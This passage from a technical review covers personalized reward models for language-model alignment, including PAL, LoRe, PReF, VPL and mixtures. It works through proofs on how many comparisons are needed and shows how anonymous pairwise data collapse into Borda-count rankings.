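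LoRe's user weights, like PAL's, are non-negative and add up to one. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their formula, with s_k(x, y) = g_k(x) · f(y). PAL fits its user weights directly, as LoRe does, although Bose and colleagues say it needs a separate module to infer a user's representation, as VPL does. Unlike PAL, LoRe averages the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone with five comparisons has as much influence on the factors as someone with 500.

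Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, let the weights take either sign, so their model, PReF, allows one person to reward what another penalises. As with all factor models, training is difficult because it has to find the weights and the factors at once. The reward multiplies one unknown by the other, so the loss has many local minima and the result depends on the starting values. PReF gets its starting values from a table of recorded choices, with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition approximates each row as a weighted sum of a few shared rows, which gives a first guess for both the weights and the factors. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss then refines them. This initialisation is most suitable when several people have judged the same pairs, and Shenfeld and colleagues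 assume such data.

Once the factors are fixed, placing a new person is again a small logistic regression, and PReF tries to make each question count. Let s be the list of differences between two responses on the factors. After some questions, the model holds a matrix

H = Σ σ′(gap) · s sᵀ + βI

where the sum runs over the pairs already asked about, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward gap, I is the identity matrix and β the strength of a penalty on large weights. The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the gap is zero, so a choice that could have gone either way adds the most information. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(sᵀH⁻¹s), and PReF asks about a pair for which this is large.

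Suppose there are two factors, length and tone, and β = 1. A person has answered five questions in which the responses differed by 2 on length and not at all on tone, and the model gave each response a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Each question adds 0.25 · 2² = 1 to the length entry of H, so H is diagonal with entries 6 and 1. A new pair that differs only by 1 on length has an uncertainty of √(1/6), or about 0.41, and a pair that differs only by 1 on tone has an uncertainty of 1, so the next question should be about tone. PReF then has a language model write two responses that differ in the required direction. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, 10 to 20 such questions are enough to determine a person's weights.

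Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind arrived at much the same design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They call the shared functions reward features and describe a person by the coefficients of a linear combination. Ordinary RLHF data is enough to learn the features, as long as each comparison has an anonymous rater label. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the coefficients. They use choices rather than questionnaires because, they note, people often cannot say why they prefer one answer to another.

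### A population and its deviations

A person's weights in LoRe or PReF mix two things: what this person shares with everybody else and what is peculiar to them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two. Their model gives person i the weights

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ

where w̄ is one list of weights for the whole population and δᵢ is the person's deviation from it. Both can have entries of either sign. As in LoRe, the factors are weighted sums of the numbers in a frozen embedding.

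Splitting the weights into w̄ and a personal deviation changes the predictions for people with little data. It does not enlarge the set of rewards that the model can represent, since any signed list of weights can be written as w̄ plus a deviation. PReF's penalty pulls a person's weights towards zero, and someone with zero weights is indifferent between all responses. Reward Basis Decomposition has a separate penalty on the size of the deviations, so a person with few recorded choices stays close to the population. For someone with no recorded choices, PReF's fitting rule gives a 50% prediction for every pair, while Reward Basis Decomposition gives the population's prediction. The population's prediction is clearly the better default if most of what people want from an answer is common to all of them.

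A developer can also measure how much accuracy the personal part adds by setting every δᵢ to zero after training, which leaves a universal reward. PAL and LoRe have no equally simple way to remove the personal part. On two datasets from real annotators, Eldagla and colleagues found that the personal part reliably added nothing to held-out accuracy.

The factors are hard to interpret. Doubling a factor and halving everyone's weight on it changes no reward, and neither does replacing two factors with their sum and difference, if the weights change to match. With signed weights, the individual factors are therefore not identifiable, so no amount of data would determine them uniquely. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable change of factors can give any factor any degree of similarity to a named concept such as "confidence" without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only the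 population's reward and each person's reward.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one narrows the choice of prototypes but still leaves more than one possible set. For example, if one reader wants 200 words and another wants 400, both can be described as blends of prototypes at 100 and 500 words, or equally well as blends of prototypes at 0 and 600. A prototype therefore does not necessarily represent a kind of person who exists.

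### Codes, clusters and mixtures

Poddar and colleagues proposed variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder network turns a person's past choices into a latent code, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network computes the reward from this code and the embedding of a response. Training adds noise to the codes, so the second network must learn to give sensible rewards for codes between those of the people in the training data.

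Because VPL's reward need not be a weighted sum, it can in principle represent tastes that the other models exclude. It could learn, for example, that people with a certain code like one-line answers and full explanations but dislike anything in between. VPL also needs no fitting for a new person, since the encoder computes a code directly from their choices. However, the encoder may return a poor code for choices unlike those in its training data, and VPL has no second step to correct it, whereas PAL and LoRe can search for the weights that best explain those choices. Bose and colleagues blame this lack of refitting for VPL's small gains when new users supplied more examples.

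The simplest way to represent a person is with a group label. Chen and colleagues describe a variant of PAL that does this by making each user's ideal point exactly one of the K prototypes. Hard clusters are easy to explain and require little data per person, but everyone in a group gets the same reward. A clustered method also needs a way to assign new people to groups. One earlier method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison personalizes only for people in its training data and gives everyone else a general profile.

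A statistical mixture resembles a blend but makes different predictions. If a person has equal weights on the prototypes at 100 and 500 words, a blend gives them an ideal length of 300 words and predicts that they pick a 300-word answer over a 100-word one about 98% of the time. A mixture assumes that they choose like each prototype half of the time. Someone with the 100-word ideal almost always picks the shorter answer and someone with the 500-word ideal almost always picks the longer one, so the mixture predicts about 51%. A blend is suitable when a person has moderate tastes, and a mixture when it is uncertain which type of person is choosing.

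MiCRo (2025) is a mixture model. It jointly fits several Bradley-Terry reward models to ordinary comparisons, with mixture weights that depend on the prompt. A second stage adapts the weights to the context in which someone is using the system. Training doesn't require the annotators' identities, so MiCRo can use the large public datasets that do not record them. But context is weaker evidence of a person's tastes than that person's own choices.

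| Model | Record of a person | Shared by everyone | Placing a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-A | K weights, none negative, sum of one | f and K ideal points | fit the weights |
| PAL-B | K weights, none negative, sum of one | f and K functions of the prompt | fit the weights |
| LoRe | weights, none negative, sum of one | reward factors | fit the weights |
| PReF | weights of either sign | reward factors | fit the weights to answers to chosen questions |
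| Reward features | coefficients | reward features | fit the coefficients |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | deviation of either sign | reward factors and population weights | fit the deviation |
| VPL | latent code | encoder and reward network | run the encoder on past choices |
| Hard clusters | group label | one reward per group | choose a group |
| MiCRo | none in training | several reward models and a rule for mixing them | adapt the mixture to the context |

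### Whom the weights cannot describe

With a single reward factor, LoRe gives everyone a weight of one, so it is a universal reward. Even if the weights only had to be non-negative, every user would rank answers in the same order, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change their ranking. The model therefore cannot fit both someone who likes long answers and someone who likes short ones. Allowing signed weights solves this, with +1 for the first person and −1 for the second, as does adding a second factor that is the exact opposite of the first. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated users with strongly conflicting tastes. LoRe with one factor predicted 51% of choices, no better than guessing, while Reward Basis Decomposition with one factor and LoRe with two each predicted about 89%.

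Requiring non-negative weights is therefore less limiting than it sounds. People with signed weights on two factors are points in a plane, and a large enough triangle encloses any finite number of them. Three factors, one at each corner, can then reproduce all of these people's preferences with non-negative weights that add up to one. In general, one extra factor is enough. Outright opposition may also be rare in practice. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their one-factor model to real people's comparisons of chatbot answers, the total weight was negative in only 13 of 1,000 user fits, although their penalty on deviations makes such reversals less likely.

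A more serious problem is that the model cannot represent users whose ideal points lie outside the convex hull of the prototypes, because the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. The hull is the line segment between two prototypes, the triangle between three, and so on. With prototypes at 100 and 500 words, the model can give a reader who wants 800 words an ideal of at most 500. It will correctly predict that this reader prefers 400 words to 100, but wrongly predict that they prefer 500 to 800. Collecting more choices from the same reader does not fix this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new users outside the hull. They suggest adding prototypes as such users arrive, but leave this for future work.

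The hull can also exclude people with ordinary tastes. In the example with prototypes at (1, 1) and (3, 5), the model places every user on the line segment between a short, simple answer and a long, technical one. A specialist in a hurry, who wants technical answers of 100 words, is at (3, 1). Neither coordinate is extreme, but no blend of the two prototypes comes near this point. A third prototype at (3, 1) would represent this reader, but training tends to put one there only if enough of the seen users have similar tastes.

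Signed weights can represent users who lie beyond the prototypes, but only in directions that the factors cover. If nobody in the training data cared about humour, nothing in training encourages the model to learn a factor for it, and the model will not distinguish a new user who differs from the others only in wanting jokes. Barreto and colleagues claim that their model can adapt to a person whose preferences are not reflected in the training data. This can hold for a new combination of familiar features, but not for a preference that requires a new feature.

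Signed weights also have no fixed total, so their overall size can reflect how consistently a person chooses. If two people have the same tastes but one answers carelessly, PReF can give the careless person weights that are, for example, one third as large, which moves the predicted choice probabilities closer to 50%. Weights that must add up to one can't represent this difference because they cannot all shrink together. Chen and colleagues allow in principle for each user to have a different link between reward gaps and choices, but their training procedure does not estimate these links.

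Reward factors can give each person their own metric if the right factors are available. Suppose the factors are ℓ and −ℓ², where ℓ is the length of an answer in hundreds of words. A person with weights 6 and 1 has the reward 6ℓ − ℓ², which peaks at 300 words. With weights 12 and 2, the reward peaks at the same length but falls off twice as fast on either side, so this person minds a wrong length more. An ideal point model with a shared metric fixes the weight on −ℓ² at one for everybody. If the weight can be negative, the reward can also have a minimum instead of a peak, which fits a reader who likes very short and very long answers and dislikes those in between.

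This freedom in the weights makes it easier to mistake chance patterns in a user's choices for real preferences, especially when a new user has made only a few choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports results consistent with this concern, from simulated users with very diverse tastes. PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of seen users but only 81.1% for unseen users, while LoRe, which restricts its weights, predicted 89.4% and 88.6%. The test favours LoRe in one respect, because each simulated user's taste is a non-negative blend of ten existing reward models.

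## Proofs on how many comparisons are needed when each annotator is known

The more free parameters a model has for each person, the more comparisons it needs from that person. Several proofs quantify this for ideal point and reward factor models. They all assume that every comparison is labeled with an identifier for the person who made it.

### Counting the unknowns

Canal and colleagues start from an idealised case in which a person who compares answers A and B reports the exact difference between the two answers' squared distances from that person's ideal point. A real choice reveals at most the sign of that difference, so learning from real annotators requires at least as many comparisons as in the idealised case.

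Substituting v = −2Mu turns every exact difference into one linear equation in M and v. For d features, the metric M has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and each person's v has d, so N people give D + dN unknowns in total. A linear system has a unique solution only if it has at least as many equations as unknowns, so the group must make at least D + dN comparisons, an average of d + D/N per person.

| People | Total, d = 10 | Per person | Total, d = 1,000 | Per person |
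|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 501,500 | 501,500 |
| 10 | 155 | 15.5 | 510,500 | 51,050 |
| 50 | 555 | 11.1 | 550,500 | 11,010 |
| 1,000 | 10,055 | 10.1 | 1,500,500 | 1,500.5 |

With ten features, one person alone has to make 65 comparisons. Fifty people need 555 in total, but only about 11 each, because they share the 55 needed to learn the metric. As more people take part, each person's share of those 55 becomes very small, but each person still has to make d comparisons (here ten) to locate their own ideal point, since nobody else's answers contain any information about it.

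The comparisons must also cover many different items. If a person's answers give the exact difference between A and B and between B and C, the difference between A and C follows. A set of n items therefore gives at most n − 1 independent facts about any one person. Canal and colleagues prove that n must be at least D + d + 1. With fewer items, some joint change to the metric and everybody's v leaves every answer the same, however many people are added. Ten features require 66 items, and 1,000 features require 501,501. A language model could easily write that many responses, but people would have to read them. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected could cover at most 129,664 different summaries.

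Having enough comparisons and items does not guarantee that the metric and ideal points can be identified. In one of the paper's examples, each item lies one unit along its own axis, and every person's ideal point has equal coordinates. Under the Euclidean metric, each person is then equally far from every item, so all the differences are zero and nobody's ideal point can be found. Such cases are rare. If the items come from a continuous random distribution, a suitable choice of pairs identifies the metric and every ideal point with exactly D + dN comparisons and D + d + 1 items. For a single person, randomly chosen pairs also work but require more comparisons by a constant factor. Canal and colleagues conjecture the same for several people but leave the proof to future work.

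### From exact differences to choices

For real choices, which give one of two answers and may be mistaken, Canal and colleagues prove a different kind of result. Suppose a developer has S comparisons in total, each a random pair put to a random person, and fits M and everyone's v by minimising a loss such as the Bradley-Terry loss. The excess loss is the amount by which the fitted model predicts new choices worse than the best possible model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

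√( (d² + dN) / S )

Keeping this bound at a fixed level takes on the order of d² + dN comparisons in total, or d + d²/N per person. As in the exact count, the comparisons needed to learn the metric are split among the N people. The exact count is a minimum for recovering M and the ideal points, while the bound for choices gives an amount of data that is enough for good predictions. The bound holds even if people do not follow the model, because it compares the fit only with the best model of that form.

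The bound is useful for showing how the need for data grows, but much less useful for estimating how much data a project needs. For ten features, 50 people and the Bradley-Terry loss, with M and v of the sizes that Canal and colleagues suggest, the leading term of their full formula falls below 0.1 only after about 72 million comparisons, or more than 1.4 million per person. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. The proof has to cover the worst case and is loose at several steps, so the 72 million figure should not be read as the number of comparisons that 50 people need.

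A further theorem shows that the fitted M and v approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that people choose according to the model and the link between reward gaps and choice probabilities is known. Ordinary choices are then enough to identify M and v. How quickly the estimates converge depends on how well the items spread over the feature space. Canal and colleagues leave open how that spread changes with d, so the theorem does not give the number of comparisons needed.

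The figures for 1,000 features suggest that estimating a full metric on a raw embedding takes too many comparisons. One remedy is to assume that M has low rank, which means that only r directions in the embedding affect distance. The total number of comparisons then drops from order d² + dN to order dr + rN. With 1,000 features, 1,000 people and r = 5, that is about 10 comparisons per person instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires the number of people to be of order d², here a million, although Canal and colleagues believe that order d would be enough. A developer can also reduce d by compressing the embedding before fitting the model, but this risks discarding a feature that some people care about.

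Canal and colleagues tested this trade-off on a small dataset in which 48 people gave their preferences between all pairs of 37 colours, each described by three numbers (lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow). With fewer than 20 pairs per person, one metric for everybody predicted held-out choices slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With more pairs, the separate metrics did better. The respondents therefore probably weighed the three features slightly differently, but the shared metric was a useful approximation while data were scarce. The metric has only six unknowns here. With thousands of features it would have far more, and data would be scarce for every user.

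### Fewer comparisons than features

Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, a very large crowd cannot make up for too few comparisons per person. If each person makes d comparisons or fewer, the answers give no information about the metric M, even with infinitely many people and exact differences.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature be length in hundreds of words, so that M is a single number, and suppose a reader reports that a 200-word answer is closer to their ideal than a 400-word answer by exactly 4 units of squared distance. The reader's ideal length is 200 words if M = 1, 250 if M = 2 and 275 if M = 4. In general, any positive M fits the report exactly if the ideal length is 300 − 100/M words. Asking a million readers one such question each would leave M just as uncertain, because each reader has their own ideal length, which can be adjusted to fit any M. A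 second question to the same reader determines M. Comparing 200 words with 600, the reader would report a difference of 16 if M = 1, 24 if M = 2 and 40 if M = 4.

The general proof works the same way. If the true M is replaced by any other metric, each of a person's answers gives one linear equation that their corrected v must satisfy. A person who made at most d comparisons has at most d equations for the d numbers in v, so a solution exists as long as the differences between the compared items are linearly independent. Wang and colleagues show that this holds for almost every set of items, provided the person's comparisons do not form a closed loop such as A with B, B with C and C with A. With an embedding of 4,000 numbers, a person's first 4,000 comparisons therefore give no information about the metric.

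The theorem allows an ideal point to lie anywhere. In the length example, M = 0.1 would require an ideal length of −700 words. If we rule out negative lengths, the one answer is enough to show that M is at least 1/3. Practical methods impose limits of this kind, for example by penalizing large parameters, so they can learn something from short questionnaires, but what they learn depends partly on the limits.

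Wang and colleagues also found an exception that needs no such limits. Suppose many of the items lie in subspaces with only r dimensions, such as lines or planes through the origin of the embedding space. When comparing items within one subspace, a person chooses as if their ideal point also lay there, even if it lies elsewhere. Only r unknown coordinates then matter for each person, and r + 1 exact comparisons from that person are enough to help determine the metric within that subspace. Once enough groups of people have compared items in enough subspaces, one can assemble the whole metric from the parts.

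With two features, M has diagonal entries m₁ and m₂ and off-diagonal entry k. One group compares answers that vary only in technicality, which gives m₁. Another compares answers that vary only in length, which gives m₂. A third group compares answers that become longer and more technical in equal steps. A step of one unit along both features has squared length m₁ + 2k + m₂, so this group's comparisons give k once m₁ and m₂ are known. No annotator needs to make more than two comparisons.

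In general, the method needs D different lines. Ten features require 55 lines and, with exact differences, 110 comparisons split among 55 people. A single person would need only 65 comparisons, but asking each person for two is reasonable. An embedding of 768 numbers, a common length for small language models, would require 295,296 lines. Using planes or larger subspaces instead of lines reduces the number of subspaces needed but increases the number of comparisons per person.

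Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with ten features, 80 lines and noisy choices. It recovered the metric reasonably well even from two comparisons per person, given enough people for each line. Its accuracy fell as the items lay further from their lines. The simulations do not address whether a language model's answers lie close enough to a few subspaces, and that question remains open. The method also leaves most of each person's tastes unknown. Someone who has compared only short answers with long ones has revealed only a preferred length, so a developer who wants to personalise answers for that person would still need to ask for more comparisons.

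### What prototypes save

PAL avoids the impossibility result by modeling each person's ideal point as a blend of K prototypes. Each person then adds K − 1 unknowns, instead of the d that a free ideal point would add. Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about how much this reduces the number of comparisons needed, one for seen users and one for unseen users.

For the seen users, suppose N people make m comparisons each, on items whose embeddings have length d. The excess loss on new pairs is then at most of order

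√( (d² + Kd + KN) / (Nm) )

again without constants and logarithms. In the numerator, d² is the cost of the metric, Kd the cost of the prototypes and KN the cost of everyone's weights. Once N is of order d², the expression simplifies to √(K/m), so the number of comparisons per person needs to grow only with K. If every person had a free ideal point, the corresponding expression would be √(d/m). For 768 features and two prototypes, that is 384 times as many comparisons per person for the same bound.

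For an embedding of 768 numbers, d² is 589,824, far more annotators than any developer is likely to recruit. With K = 2 and that many annotators, the expression is about √(3/m). With 1,000 annotators it is about √(593/m), so each would have to make roughly 200 times as many comparisons to reach the same value. However, this is an upper bound, which guarantees a certain accuracy with enough annotators but does not show that PAL fails with fewer. A network that starts from a good embedding may need to change the metric very little, and the proof does not take that into account.

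For an unseen user who makes m comparisons, the excess loss is at most of order

√( (d² + K²d) / N ) + √(K/m)

where N is still the number of people in the training data, each of whom also made m comparisons. The term √(K/m) is the cost of finding the newcomer's weights. The other term measures how well the metric and prototypes carry over from the people in training to somebody new, and it shrinks only when more people join the training data. Asking the same people more questions does not reduce it. That is sensible for prototypes, since 50 people may all lack a taste that the next person has, however thoroughly one questions them. It is less convincing for the metric, which the same people could help to pin down by answering more questions, so the d² in this term is probably an artefact of the proof.

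The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. The term with N has a factor of 18. With 768 features, two prototypes and the parameter sizes that Chen and colleagues use to interpret their result, this term falls below 1 only when the training data include about 192 million people, assuming the loss changes no faster than its input. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the number of comparisons needed from a newcomer grows with K and not with d, but it gives no usable figure for how many people to recruit.

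Both theorems also make assumptions that practical versions of PAL do not meet. They cover PAL-A with a linear f, not the two-layer version or PAL-B. They also describe the parameters with the lowest training loss. Training may not find these parameters because PAL's loss, unlike that of Canal and colleagues, can have local minima.

The assumption about the items is further from practice. Both answers in every pair must come independently from a uniform distribution on a sphere, making all directions in the embedding space equally likely. In practice, two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually much of their content, and their embeddings tend to lie close together. The proof for seen users needs the uniform distribution because it spreads the differences between answers evenly over all d directions. If the differences lay mostly along one direction, the bound from the same steps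 would rise from √(K/m) to √(Kd/m), which is no better than the bound for free ideal points. PAL might still do well on such data, since the work on subspaces shows that this kind of structure can help, but the theorem does not cover this case.

The theorems hold whether or not people are blends of K prototypes, because they compare the fitted model with the best blend. If a person lies outside the convex hull of the prototypes, PAL can come very close to the best blend and still predict some of that person's choices wrongly. A larger K makes such errors rarer, but each extra prototype increases the number of comparisons every person must make.

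### Which differences between people help

The theorems so far set conditions on the number of people but not on how much their tastes differ. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks what kind of variety a population needs. In the paper's model, the reward is a weighted sum of J shared factors, as in LoRe and PReF, and the learner has to find both the factors and each user's weights.

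Kang also uses a different measure of success, regret, which is the reward of the user's best response minus the reward of the response the model ranks first. The reason is that a model can mispredict many choices and still identify the response a user would like best. In each round, a user arrives with a prompt, the system samples some responses, the user picks one, and the system refits its model to all the choices so far. Learning is fast if the total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. With a fixed dataset, learning is fast if each tenfold reduction in expected regret requires the same number of additional comparisons.

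According to Kang, fast learning is possible if and only if the users' weights span the directions in factor space that can change somebody's best response. Suppose the learner's estimate of a response's J factor values is slightly wrong, with error c. For user i, with weights wᵢ, this changes the response's reward by wᵢ · c. If the factors are length and tone, and two users have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0), an error in tone, c = (0, 1), changes neither user's reward, so the learner cannot detect it from their choices. It would change the reward of a third user with weights (1, 1) by 1, so that user's choices could reveal it. Kang's condition requires the average of (wᵢ · c)² over users and responses to stay above a fixed positive number for every error that would cause wrong recommendations while leaving the weights almost right. The condition holds whenever the weights span all J dimensions.

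For the "if" half, suppose the users are diverse enough. Then any mistaken model that would give someone the wrong response also mispredicts some users' choices by at least a fixed amount. Ordinary comparisons therefore provide evidence against it, and the probability that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The expected regret per round also falls exponentially, so the total expected regret is finite. The system does not have to try unusual responses on purpose, because it always samples with some randomness and the differences between users make the resulting comparisons informative enough.

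For the "only if" half, suppose the users are not diverse enough. Two models can then predict almost the same choices for everybody and still differ on which response is best for someone. Telling the models apart takes many comparisons, just as it takes many tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time. Until the learner has enough data, it will recommend the wrong response under one model or the other. Kang concludes that total regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, for any learner that keeps sampling responses roughly as often as the starting language model does.

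This half seems to have a problem. Kang assumes that in every candidate model each user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. If two models predict almost the same choices for every user, they assign almost the same rewards, up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. When no reward differs by as much as half the margin, both models have the same best response. Kang's other main assumption, that the candidate models form a compact set, rules out larger differences on rare responses. The two models that the argument relies on therefore cannot exist under the paper's assumptions, and the diversity condition appears to hold automatically. Consistent with this, the theorem for fixed datasets reaches the fast rate from the same two assumptions without requiring diversity.

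The margin assumption will often fail with language models, but the idea behind the "only if" half is still plausible when it does. A user may have several nearly equal favourites among possible answers, so a small error in the factors can change which one comes first. But choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does the user very little harm. A total proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds also grows slowly, only doubling between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. A lack of diversity probably does more harm to newcomers, whom Kang's regret does not include, because the model may never have learned the factors they care about.

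A fixed limit on regret can still be high. Kang simulated ten users with ten factors, checked that their weights were diverse, and ran 400,000 rounds at each of three levels of randomness in the sampling. Total regret flattened out each time, as the theory predicts. In the run that settled soonest, the last wrong recommendation came in round 102,781, after the average user had made about 10,000 comparisons.

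## Proofs on what anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Many large preference datasets do not record who made each choice, so they show only how often one answer to a prompt beats another. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), these rates are the preference information that pairwise data contain. No analysis of such data can therefore distinguish two populations with the same rates on every pair, however many people answer.

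### Two populations with the same rates

Suppose people rank three answers, a, b and c, and always choose according to their ranking. In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. In another, all six rankings are equally common.

| Ranking, best first | Two camps | All rankings |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 1/6 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1/6 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1/6 |
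| c, a, b | 0 | 1/6 |
| c, b, a | 1/2 | 1/6 |

In both populations, each of the answers a, b and c beats each of the others half of the time. Yet b is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the people in the second. A developer who wants to give everyone their favourite answer can drop b for the first population, but dropping it for the second would deny a third of users their favourite.

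A universal reward fits both datasets perfectly by giving all three answers the same score, so a good fit is not evidence that people share one reward. Adding more answers leaves even more undetermined. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and the shares of people with each ranking must add up to one. That leaves five unknowns, with only three pairwise rates to determine them. With five answers, there are 119 unknowns and ten rates.

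Knowing that two choices came from the same person is enough to tell these two populations apart. If each person compares b with a and then with c, nobody in the first population picks b both times, but a third of the second does.

### What a line adds

Ideal point models rule out some rankings in advance, which can make up for the missing identifiers. Suppose a, b and c lie in that order on a line and everyone prefers the nearest answer. Only four rankings are then possible, and only one of them, a, b, c, puts a ahead of b. The rate at which a beats b is therefore the share of people with that ranking, and the other shares follow by subtraction:

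- share of a, b, c = P(a beats b)
- share of b, a, c = P(a beats c) − P(a beats b)
- share of b, c, a = P(b beats c) − P(a beats c)
- share of c, b, a = 1 − P(b beats c)

If the three rates are 20%, 50% and 90%, the shares are 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, so 70% of people like b best.

This works because a person picks a over b exactly when their ideal point is on a's side of the midpoint between the two. The rate at which people pick a over b is therefore the share of ideal points on a's side. With many answers spread along the line, anonymous choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of ideal points, but not any individual's ideal point.

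This result depends mostly on the assumption of a line. When all three rates are 50%, the formulas give shares of 50%, 0%, 0% and 50%, which is the population with two camps. The rates would also be 50% if all six rankings were equally common. A developer who assumes the line would then conclude that nobody's favourite is b, when it is the favourite of a third of the users. Users who answer at random also produce three rates of 50%, and the formulas would divide them into the same two camps.

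Some rates can rule out the assumption that the answers lie on a line in the order a, b, c. If a beats b 60% of the time but beats c only 50% of the time, the share of people who rank the answers b, a, c would have to be −10%, which is impossible. But if every rate is 50%, the data fit a line equally well with a, b or c in the middle. The developer has to get the order from another source, such as the embedding, and the choices cannot confirm it.

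### Borda count

Developers who fit a universal reward do not try to recover the population, but their training still combines people's preferences in a particular way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which way. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was applying. Their theorem states that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. For n answers,

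BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ P(a beats b)

where the sum runs over all n answers, and an answer "beats" itself half of the time. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, changing any one score slightly makes no difference to the loss. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, this requires

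Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

for every answer a. The fitted model therefore gives each answer the same total of wins as the data. The left side increases with r(a), so the answer with more wins gets the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score that can take any value for each answer. A real network has to generalise between answers, so it will follow the Borda count only approximately.

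A Borda count is computed from who wins each comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the result matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of reward from this information and the other 20% gain ten. Including it raises the average reward by 1.2 units, but 80% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences. Someone who likes a best and b almost as much can help a by voting against b whenever it appears.

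Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and give an example in which it favours an answer that few people want. Three equally common types of reader judge summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. But types A and C both choose it over the short one 73% of the time, and type B only 5% of the time, so it wins 50.3% of those comparisons. It beats the long summary by the same margin and comes first in the Borda count. The margin is tiny, so a lightly trained language model would write medium summaries only slightly more often than the others, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer would write only medium summaries.

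The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types give three answers the rewards 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4. The second answer has the highest average. If 2% of the sampled answers are copies of the third, DPO ranks the second answer above the first, but at 4% it ranks the first above the second. More data does not help, because Bradley-Terry training fits the collected pairs as closely as possible and gives more weight to pairs that occur more often. Shirali and colleagues checked how common this is by estimating rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of pairs could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

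Two related papers describe the same weakness differently. *The Sign Estimator* finds that pooled fitting gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, uses social choice theory to define a worst-case measure for methods that fit a single preference model to users with different preferences.

### Why average reward is out of reach

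Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for everyone should maximise the average reward across types. Choices determine each type's reward only up to an additive constant, so a rule such as "help whoever is worst off" could give different results depending on the constants used. Under weak conditions, only rules that maximise a weighted sum of the rewards avoid this problem, and weighting each person equally is the natural default.

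Provably, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, even with just two answers and two types of people. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer A, with a reward gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 51.7% of the comparisons, but B's average reward is higher by 0.5. If everyone instead preferred A by a gap of about 0.07, A would still win 51.7%, but A's average reward would be higher. The data are the same in both cases, so any method that ranks the answers correctly in one case ranks them incorrectly in the other.

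The Bradley-Terry model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, so someone who answers carelessly has little weight in this average. Someone who cares deeply but finds the two answers hard to compare will also seem to care little. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine people's rewards is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged groups more weight.

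Knowing only which choices came from the same person allows an approximate correction. To a first approximation, A's win rate depends on the average gap and on how much the gap varies between people. Anonymous choices do not reveal this variance, but pairs of choices by the same person do. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model on such pairs to predict the probability that one person makes both choices. When they give the model the same comparison twice, it estimates how often a person would pick A both times. If everyone were alike, this would equal the square of A's win rate, so any excess shows that people differ.

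In the example with 70% and 30%, the square is 26.7% and the true figure is 37.4%. Even with the correct average gap, their formula converts the difference into a variance of 1.9, but the real variance is 5.25. The estimate is too low because a person with a gap of 4 already picks B 98% of the time, so a larger gap would barely change how often they pick it. This may be why corrections stronger than the theory implies did better in their simulations.

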